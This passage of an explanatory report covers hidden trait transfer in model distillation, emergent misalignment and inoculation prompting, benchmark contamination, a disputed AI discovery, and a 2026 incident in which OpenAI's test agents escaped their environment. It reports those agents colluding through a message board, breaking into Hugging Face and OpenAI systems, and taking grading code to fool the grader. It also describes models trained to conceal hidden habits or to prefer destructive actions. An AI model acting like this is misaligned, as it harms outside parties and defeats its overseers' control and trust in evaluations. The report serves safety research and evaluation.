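These limits are serious because van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA, as did most of the distillation experiments described below. A large developer that trains all of a model's weights might see much less transfer. But the original experiments produced strong effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trained its models, so LoRA may not fully explain the transfer.

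### Destructive habits in AI agents

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous habit could carry over in the same way as a harmless preference for owls. They trained a teacher model, based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, such as dealing with a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and preparing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool, and trained a student model on the rest.

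The experiment tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as "Dealing with a suspicious file", where it could delete the file or do something reversible, like archiving it. The experiment also included two kinds of control student. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

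| Model | Chose a destructive action first, planning in one step | Chose a destructive action first, over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no extra training | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% |

In the one-step test, the deleting teacher's student was 34.3 percentage points more destructive than the original model. But the controls show that part of this increase did not come from the teacher's habit of deleting. All the teachers wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and their students learned to act hastily too, which sometimes led to destructive choices.

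In the second test, the agents could look up a file's details or the relevant policy before acting. Both control students then behaved almost like the original model, while the deleting teacher's student was still 20.0 points above the reversible-action control. About 34% of that student's attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model. This result is more convincing because the control had learned the same style of planning.

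The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 35.5% is an average over three training runs, which gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Dang and colleagues could not find how the habit was transmitted, but their own filter may have played a part. It kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the deleting teacher's 400 plans in the three runs, but nearly all of the control teachers' plans. The student might have learned something about the teacher from which tasks had no surviving plans. If so, an inspector could approve every remaining plan and still miss the problem. The filter cannot be the full explanation, since the habit also transferred between larger models whose plans mostly passed it.

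A second AI model checked the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one of 1,200, and new students trained on the rest were no less destructive. The original students also did about as well as the untrained model on general knowledge, science and math tests, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the habit. They mostly obeyed explicit orders not to destroy things.

Dang and colleagues conclude that developers should test both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks and treat "distillation provenance as part of the safety story for any deployed agent". Their results support this if provenance means which model wrote the data and how that model behaves.

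### How much of a fault carries over

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how a student's safety declines as its teacher gets worse. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote, in five steps from slight to severe. At each step, the teacher answered harmless questions and a student of the same model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same questions. The researchers then gave the models 100 harmful requests and calculated

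transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

where each rate is the share of requests that got an unsafe answer. A ratio of 0 means that the student inherited none of the damage, and a ratio of 1 means that it inherited all of it.

For the most severely weakened Qwen2.5 teacher, the ratio was (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Less severely weakened teachers also passed damage to the Qwen student, but less of it. With Llama-2, however, when the teacher gave unsafe answers to 45% of the requests, the student did so for only 5%, little more than the control's 2%. When the teacher's rate reached 94%, the student's rose to 25%, a ratio of 0.25. The highest reliable ratio for Llama-2 was 0.32.

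A developer therefore can't estimate a student's safety by assuming that its teacher's faults shrink by a fixed amount. König and colleagues did not test a random adjustment of the same strength, so some of the students' decline might come from learning from a teacher that had been altered in any way, rather than specifically from one that refuses less.

### Teachers and students with different base models

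König and colleagues always used the same model as teacher and student. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried different models for the two roles. They began with 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Each had a secret habit, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained not to admit it. They trained students on these models' replies to everyday requests, then asked teachers and students about hidden habits.

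Under the most direct questioning, the teachers confessed in 22% of their answers on average. Among students that started from the same underlying model as the teachers, the confession rate peaked at 65% during training. The students had apparently learned about the habit more readily than they learned to hide it. Filtering out replies that openly displayed the habit made no significant difference.

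When Prasanna and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on the same data, it confessed in only 18% of its answers, so the gain disappeared. Its size may be part of the reason, since it differs from the teachers in size as well as base model. Another student, which shared the teachers' pretrained base but had different later training, confessed in 63% of its answers. This suggests the pretrained base matters more than later training.

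Liu and colleagues compared models that were closer in size. They used a prompt to make the teacher models malicious, had them write lists of numbers, and measured how often student models trained on those lists gave malicious answers.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

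Llama students hardly became malicious even when their teacher was also Llama, so the Llama column shows little. The Qwen and Gemma students became malicious, but only when their teacher was the same model. This was despite Liu and colleagues favoring transfer by choosing the 10,000 lists, out of each teacher's 40,000, with the highest preference gaps according to the student. A plausible explanation is that a faint bias in numbers pushes a model toward the trait only if the model already links those numbers to the trait, as a copy of the teacher does.

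Behavior can sometimes pass between different base models. In a second experiment by Prasanna and colleagues, a preference for an animal passed from Qwen to Llama through filtered chat and math answers. Dang and colleagues found that a Qwen student of their Llama teacher was 9.3 points more destructive after training. This is weak evidence because they trained no Qwen controls and learning from a harmless teacher had raised the Llama student's rate by 15.2 points in the same test.

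The best evidence of transfer between different models comes from *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026). Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people to reach an operational goal, and another to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They then trained three other models on these answers and tested them on decisions where reaching a goal would put people at risk. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, and 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one.

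Ministral-8B also shifted in the expected direction, though number lists had barely affected it in the experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues. A teacher's habits probably have more ways to show in a written solution to a science problem than in a list of numbers. The difference between the two teachers' students remained after another model paraphrased all the answers. It shrank a good deal when Tang and Yen excluded from training the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have written different things, falling from 23.5 points to 9.5 for Granite.

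The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and it almost disappeared when Granite was the student. Standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the students, so a buyer who ran only those tests would have missed the shift in how the models made decisions.

These results limit what anyone can infer about copying between companies. A company that copies a rival's answers usually trains its own base model on them, so the 78% for Trump and the 35.5% for destructive actions are poor predictors of what its model would pick up. When the base models differed, results ranged from no detectable transfer to a shift of more than 20 points. Prasanna and colleagues also trained their students on the teacher's probabilities for the 20 likeliest next tokens, which is more information than a customer who copies text would normally get.

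In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher model a fault. But a company copying a leading commercial model starts with a teacher whose developer has tried to make it safe, so the student might inherit some of its caution. The students of the harm-avoiding teacher did become more careful.

The same-model experiments are more relevant to businesses that lawfully adapt free models such as Llama, as many do. If a bank trains its version of Llama on answers from a vendor's version, the two share a base model, which is when hidden traits carry over best. The bank should therefore test the vendor's model for faults even if the contract is sound.

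### The reason given for insecure code

Other researchers kept a model's training answers identical and changed only the request. Their work grew out of research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

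Betley and colleagues also made an educational version of the data. The insecure answers were the same, but now the user asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers' explanation is that an assistant seems malicious if it inserts flaws without being asked, but is just being helpful if it supplies them for a class.

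Dubiński and colleagues found that the educational reason had not completely removed the misalignment. After they trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, on topics such as gender roles and making quick money. But when they presented the same questions as class material "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. A version trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the class wording, so the result does not hold for every model.

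The purpose stated in the training text changed the models' behavior here, regardless of the developer's actual purpose. A university that collected insecure code for a course but left that reason out of the prompts would risk the broad misalignment. A saboteur would get the better-behaved model if every prompt falsely said the code was for a course.

Mixing bad data with good can hide the damage in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes: 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Someone who did not know about the recipes would have had no reason to test the model on fishing.

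### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* deliberately uses the effect seen with the educational requests. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning a model on math answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model often used capitals but answered in English.

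They then tried the method on emergent misalignment by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. This almost eliminated the broad misbehavior caused by three datasets. One was the insecure code, another showed models cheating at their tasks, and the third contained only odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The inoculated models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset, including writing insecure code.

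The instruction has to describe the fault. A meaningless string did not help, and neither did an instruction that talked about writing code without mentioning errors. Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the bad answers less surprising. If a model would write a flawed program 1% of the time, the training loss for that program, −ln 0.01, is about 4.6. If the instruction raises the chance to 60%, the loss is only 0.5, and training has much less reason to change the model's general character. (The percentages are invented.)

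*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports on a later variant, which inoculates the model in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, 21% of the model's answers to similar questions were misaligned, compared with 49% for a model that wasn't inoculated. On other subjects, the rates were 17% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about as well on the others.

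Inoculation can also block subliminal learning, but Prasanna and colleagues found that it worked better when the instruction named the animal more exactly. This is a problem for a developer with undocumented data, who may not know what fault to name. But a rough description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues weakened a backdoor by telling the model during training that it was evil only when the user's message contained "an unusual token". They did not have to identify the token or the examples the attacker had altered.

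Behavior suppressed by inoculation can come back. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a dataset that mixed 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner, with about 3,000 ordinary ones. When asked their names in the format of those 90 examples, uninoculated models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Of ten models inoculated with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven did so at most 1% of the time. Putting that instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, led to "Hitler" in many answers.

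*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, after inoculation prompting, a prompt revives the behavior more strongly when it produces internal activity similar to that produced by the original training instruction. Similarity in internal activity predicted this better than similarity in wording. Knowing which instruction the developer used therefore lets a tester look for dangerous prompts that produce similar activity instead of guessing.

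Who wrote the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using the same questions and inoculating instruction. One version was trained on wrong answers written by GPT-4.1, and the other on wrong answers written by a Qwen model. With the instruction restored, the version trained on GPT-4.1's answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the version trained on Qwen's. Training on its own answers also helped a DeepSeek model considerably, but it did not help Qwen.

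### Lawful and unlawful acquisition

None of these studies compares lawfully and unlawfully acquired data. The researchers varied the teacher's traits, the base model, or the words around the answers, each of which changes the contents of the training data or the model trained on it. The results are good reasons to ask which model wrote a dataset and what its prompts contained, but they are not evidence that theft or a breach of terms makes a model behave worse.

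Researchers could take the same thousand books from a pirate library and from a publisher, as each source supplies them, and train a set of models on each version. The experiment would be pointless if the two versions were identical. If the models differed, the researchers could correct the missing pages, scanning errors and uploaders' notes one at a time to find out which caused the difference.

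Researchers could also add a sentence to every pirated book saying that someone had stolen it. The insecure-code experiments make it plausible that a model would learn something from such a sentence. But the sentence would have the same effect in a copy the developer had bought.

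## Test scores when the model may have seen the answers

Test questions in the training data, like stolen books, affect a model only through their contents. A model that learned a benchmark's answers can score well without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. The size of the error in its score depends on how many of the questions the model saw and how much seeing them helped.

### How much the score rises

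Let c be the share of test items the model has seen, m its success rate on those items, and t its success rate on items it hasn't seen. Its score is then

S = c × m + (1 − c) × t

Suppose a model has seen a fifth of the problems in a coding test. It gets 95% of those right but solves only half of the new ones. Its score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 59%. A buyer who relies on that score will expect the model to solve 59 of every 100 new problems, but it will solve about 50.

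The inflation is S − t, which equals c × (m − t), or nine percentage points here. Weak models gain more than strong ones. A model that solves 90% of new problems would gain only one point from the same exposure, because it would have solved most of the seen problems anyway. Contamination can therefore reverse a ranking. The model that scores 59% would rank above an uncontaminated model that scores 55%, although the uncontaminated model is better at new problems.

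Outsiders seldom know c and can't work it out from a single score. If m is 95%, a score of 59% could mean any of the following.

| Share of items the model has seen | Success rate on new items |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 44% |
| 40% | 35% |

The formula assumes that seen and unseen problems are equally hard, which may be wrong. Famous problems probably leak most often, and some of them are easy. If the model would have solved 80% of the seen problems unaided, exposure added only three points to its score. Training on leaked problems may also teach the model something general, which would raise t and be a real gain in ability.

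Marking every leaked item wrong, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did with Baidu's model, overcorrects. In the coding example, it would give a score of 40%, ten points below the model's success rate on new problems.

The formula has no term for how the developer got the questions. If one developer stole them, another licensed them, and a third collected them by accident in a web crawl, their models would all score 59% as long as they trained on the same items in the same way. A thief might get complete worked solutions where a crawler finds only a few forum comments. The thief's model would then have a higher m, but licensing the same solutions would inflate the score just as much.

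Honesty about access does help. A developer that announces it has the questions lets readers discount its score, whether or not it had permission.

### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and kept them unpublished so that developers could not train on them. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored slightly over 25% on FrontierMath (Fortune, 2025). Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for their work.

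According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the questions and solutions for all but a *held-out set* of 50, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

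Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. It then announced the partnership and updated its paper, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. That became public in January 2025, after one of Epoch AI's contractors complained online that contributors had not been informed.

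Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and told critics that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. In a fuller account, Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it had not done so systematically.

Besiroglu also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Fortune asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training, but the company had not replied when the article appeared. An OpenAI researcher separately denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

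An unwritten promise is hard for outsiders to check, and this one, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. A ban on training doesn't stop a developer from inflating a score by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one that does best. Suppose 20 versions would each solve 25% of such problems in the long run, and the developer tests all of them on the same 250 problems. Luck alone would typically shift each score by 2.7 points. If those shifts are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 30% on average. Versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so the real effect would be smaller.

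The held-out set was a sensible answer to both worries, but it came too late for anyone to use it to check the score that OpenAI announced in December. Besiroglu said it "enables us to independently verify" what models can do, while Epoch AI wrote that it was still finalizing the 50 problems.

Fifty problems are also too few to reveal modest inflation. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance could produce a 13-point gap between its scores on the 250 problems OpenAI has solutions to and the 50 it doesn't. A model that had gained five points from exposure would probably pass the check.

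In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath, and it scored about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had reported in December. This drop doesn't show that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December. OpenAI may also have given its model more computing time, and the two tests used different selections of problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the benchmark.

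OpenAI paid for the problems and owned them, but its score was as hard to interpret as it would have been if the company had stolen the same files from Epoch AI. A developer that stole the files and never opened them would have a more trustworthy score than one that owned them and used them to choose between models. The access also made comparisons lopsided, because OpenAI could study most of the problems and its competitors could not.

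OpenAI owns the problems, so it was allowed to have them, but the mathematicians have a different complaint. Some of them might have refused to write the problems if they had known who would get them. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. This is fairer to contributors, but it doesn't make a sponsor's score any less uncertain.

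### Twin tests and marker strings

The most direct way to look for contamination is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one and compare the scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8k, a widely used set of grade-school math problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes their new test, GSM1k, which has more than a thousand problems written by people. The team checked that the two sets were similar in how often people solved them and how many steps the solutions took. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while many leading models of the time showed little drop.

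The gap between the two scores estimates c × (m − t), so the tester doesn't need to know which items the model saw. But the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the tests match in difficulty. If the new problems are slightly harder, a model that never saw the answers will look contaminated. Matching difficulty is fairly easy for problems about buying apples and much harder for research mathematics.

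A twin test also does not reveal when a developer has trained a model on thousands of imitations of the original. The imitations raise scores on both tests equally, so no gap appears, even if the model does badly on problems in any other style. Once a new test is published, later models may have trained on it too.

*Marker strings*, also called canary strings, take less work. The makers of a benchmark put a long random string in its files so that developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. Testers can also ask a finished model to complete the string. A model that succeeds was almost certainly trained on text containing it, though this doesn't prove that the model learned any answers.

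The method fails when somebody copies the questions without the string, for instance into a blog post or a translation. It also depends on developers filtering out text that contains the string. A model may have been trained on the string without being able to repeat it. For some benchmarks the string would have come too late, because the answers were on the internet before anyone turned them into a test.

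### SWE-bench Verified

Models may have seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024 and which became a standard measure of programming ability. Its 500 tasks come from problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 public Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It must then write its own fix that passes tests it can't see.

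In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI had found both contamination and faulty tasks, and the faulty tasks made the contamination easier to see.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, and the fault was often that the hidden tests required details the description never mentioned. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

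A model that has seen the original fix can pass tests that require a name missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that the setting was perhaps added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, which suggests that it remembered later documentation.

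Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 would have failed all of them without prior exposure, exposure to these tasks alone raised its score by about six points. It may have solved some by lucky guesses, so the true figure is probably lower. For comparison, the best published score rose by six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI then ran a *memorization check*, an attempt to get a model to recite the test. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, correct repair and hidden tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get three other models to reveal task details, adjusting its approach to their answers. Another model judged how much new information each answer contained. OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5's questions had revealed too much.

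All three models recalled something from at least some tasks. In the most striking example, Gemini 3 Flash was given little more than a task's identification number and reproduced details of the description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames. After GPT-5 quoted part of another task's description, GPT-5.2 recalled the line of code at the center of the repair.

OpenAI's example from Claude Opus 4.5 is less convincing. Claude recited several lines of code and the comment above them word for word, but the original fix deleted those lines, so any model taking the test would find them in the code it was given. GPT-5's question had also mentioned the behavior the fix was supposed to stop. The recitation shows that Claude had memorized an old version of the file, which is weaker evidence that it knew the answer.

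Memorization checks can also miss exposure, because a model may remember enough to choose the right function name without being able to recite the fix on request. Even when a model can recite the fix, the check does not measure how much exposure raised its score. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it did not publish a corrected score for any model.

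OpenAI had a commercial interest in which tests other companies use. But its own model was among those that reproduced answers from memory, and anyone can compare the published outputs with the original repairs.

In the memorization check, contamination was much rarer on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended instead, and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation because OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A review with AI agents found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and a review by software engineers found them in 34.1%.

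By then, the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is surprisingly high for a test with so many faults. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks were faulty mainly because their tests checked too little, which can let bad work pass. If the other faulty tasks, about 25%, all rejected correct work, a model with no hidden knowledge would score at most about 75%. Models can sometimes guess what an unreasonable test requires, so a higher score does not prove contamination, but it is a reason to check which faulty tasks the models passed.

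### Private tests

OpenAI now favors tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. This prevents most accidental contamination, because crawlers cannot collect unpublished questions. It also makes faults harder for outsiders to find, because they cannot inspect the tasks and answers as OpenAI's engineers could with SWE-bench Verified, which was public.

Private tests can fail in other ways too. FrontierMath was private, but the company with the best-known score had most of the answers. Anyone who tests a closed model over the internet has to send the questions to its developer's computers. A breach like the one at Mercor might expose the tasks or the grading rubrics, and some AI agents search for grading information during the test. A small private test also becomes less useful when testers reuse it, because developers can choose between models by their scores on it.

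Repeated testing matters less if the test's owner replaces some questions each time. The owner can then compare scores on old and new questions, so each round is also a small twin test. Replacing questions is hard in subjects like research mathematics, where an expert may take days to write a single good problem.

### A disputed enzyme discovery

A similar question arises when a company credits its model with a scientific discovery. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing technology, as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA.

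In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe having Claude search 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude found a family of these enzymes in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a series of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic ran about 950 agents for 21 hours.

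Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognized the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team members called the systems "jumbotrons" but had published nothing about them. They used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts.

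Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence for Anthropic's account. They report that in records of the agents' work, Claude examines the DNA directly and notices the unusual repeats, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes an unaided discovery plausible, but it doesn't rule out earlier exposure, because a model that had learned in training that such repeats were interesting might do the same things.

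The match with the Copenhagen team's work is not strong evidence of exposure either. The enzymes were known from earlier studies, and anyone who searched the databases could find the DNA. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". If several groups found the pattern independently, a model could have found it too.

It is also unclear how much the scientists contributed. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited Claude "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis. These statements are compatible if Anthropic's post described only the search. Publishing the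 full initial prompt and the records would help outsiders judge whether the scientists steered Claude toward the answer.

Anthropic could test for exposure more directly by repeating the search with a model it trained before the Copenhagen team first told Claude about the repeats. If the older model found the same system, exposure would not be needed to explain the discovery. If it failed, that might be because it was a weaker model.

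The team's nickname for the system, "jumbotron", might also serve as an accidental marker string. It would be suspicious if a model from before the dispute used that name after seeing only the DNA, although the name is fairly natural for something found in jumbo phages. The name's absence would prove very little.

If Claude had prior exposure to the pattern, the episode would still show that agents can search an enormous database and write up the results, but not that they noticed something nobody had pointed out to them. Permission would not change that judgment. Even if the Copenhagen team had agreed to let Anthropic train on its conversations, it would still deserve credit for seeing the pattern first. Without such an agreement, the team would also have a complaint about the use of its unpublished work.

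Some biologists think the achievement was modest even if Claude had no help. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, summarizing MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange gene cluster is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic doesn't yet know what this system does, and its technical report acknowledges that the authors have not shown the enzyme to be active.

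The genes and the repeats exist regardless of the dispute. Other laboratories can look at the same DNA and test the enzyme, and their results will not depend on who noticed it first. If the enzyme turns out to be useful in medicine, patients will benefit whoever gets the credit. A benchmark score, however, is useful only as a measure of ability, because the answers are already known, so it can lose most of its value if the model saw those answers in training.

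### Safety tests

A small rise in a safety test score can make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model responds safely to 90% of the dangerous requests it hasn't seen and to all of those it has. If it has seen 90% of the requests in a test, it will score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 99%. That is only nine points higher than if it had seen none of them, but a buyer would expect the model to fail on 1% of new dangerous requests instead of 10%.

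Developers have good reasons to train on known attacks. When testers find a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, the developer should fix the problem, and the best fixes also protect against attacks that nobody has tried. But if the developer then tests the model on the same prompts, the score shows only whether it learned those examples. Testing whether it learned to refuse similar requests requires new prompts.

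Safety tests are also easier to pass just by recognizing them. A model needs the answer to benefit from a leaked math problem, but in a test of refusals the right response is usually obvious. A model that has learned what such tests look like may behave well on any of them, even if it has never seen the particular questions. A memorization check could easily miss this, because the model may have no text to recite. A twin test could miss it too, since a close copy of a safety test still looks like a safety test.

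Testers therefore need to change the setting as well as the questions. The fault in the models trained on poisonous fish recipes appeared when a user mentioned a fishing trip, so a standard set of questions would have missed it. A tester might put a dangerous request inside an ordinary office task and remove any wording familiar from published tests.

The pharmacist who wants a model to answer customers' questions about medicines can do some of this herself. If she writes 200 new questions the way her customers would ask them, and the model answers all of them safely, she can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1.5% of such questions. This holds whatever was in the training data, as long as her questions are typical and the model does not behave differently because it recognizes a test.

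## AI agents that took grading material themselves

In the earlier cases, people or companies obtained the data and the model only learned from it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, apparently to learn how the test would score them. The break-in was the agents' own behavior, so it bears directly on whether to trust them.

### A test with impossible tasks

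OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the agent broke in. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to find the limits of the models' abilities, but it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

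Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended because the flaw did not allow a break-in; the benchmark's makers put the share at 30–40%. One of these stuck agents found it could leave messages for the others in the service they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

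The impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face said the intrusion also reached five customer datasets.

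### What the agents wanted

The agents could have passed the test before the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task from public information. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, to check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never set up that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

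METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. It had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the grader or get its code, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI and Hugging Face, however, describe the attack as an attempt to steal answers. METR's account fits better with the fact that the agents already had the flags. But METR's percentages are uncertain, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack.

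The difference helps predict what such agents will do next. An agent looking only for answers can stop once it has them, but one trying to learn how the grader works may continue after finding the right answer, as these did. What it learns could help it fool graders on other tests.

Many of the agents recognized that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR's search of the transcripts found no agent that tried to alert a human and only three to six that considered it.

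### Grading code from OpenAI's own systems

The agents found little at Hugging Face that helped them fool the grader. On July 19, agents got further inside OpenAI. In one run, they escaped their test environment through a publicly known flaw. In another, agents built on a different unreleased model regained administrator control using access material that earlier agents had left behind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes an OpenAI account in which five agents used what others had worked out to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and take private grading code.

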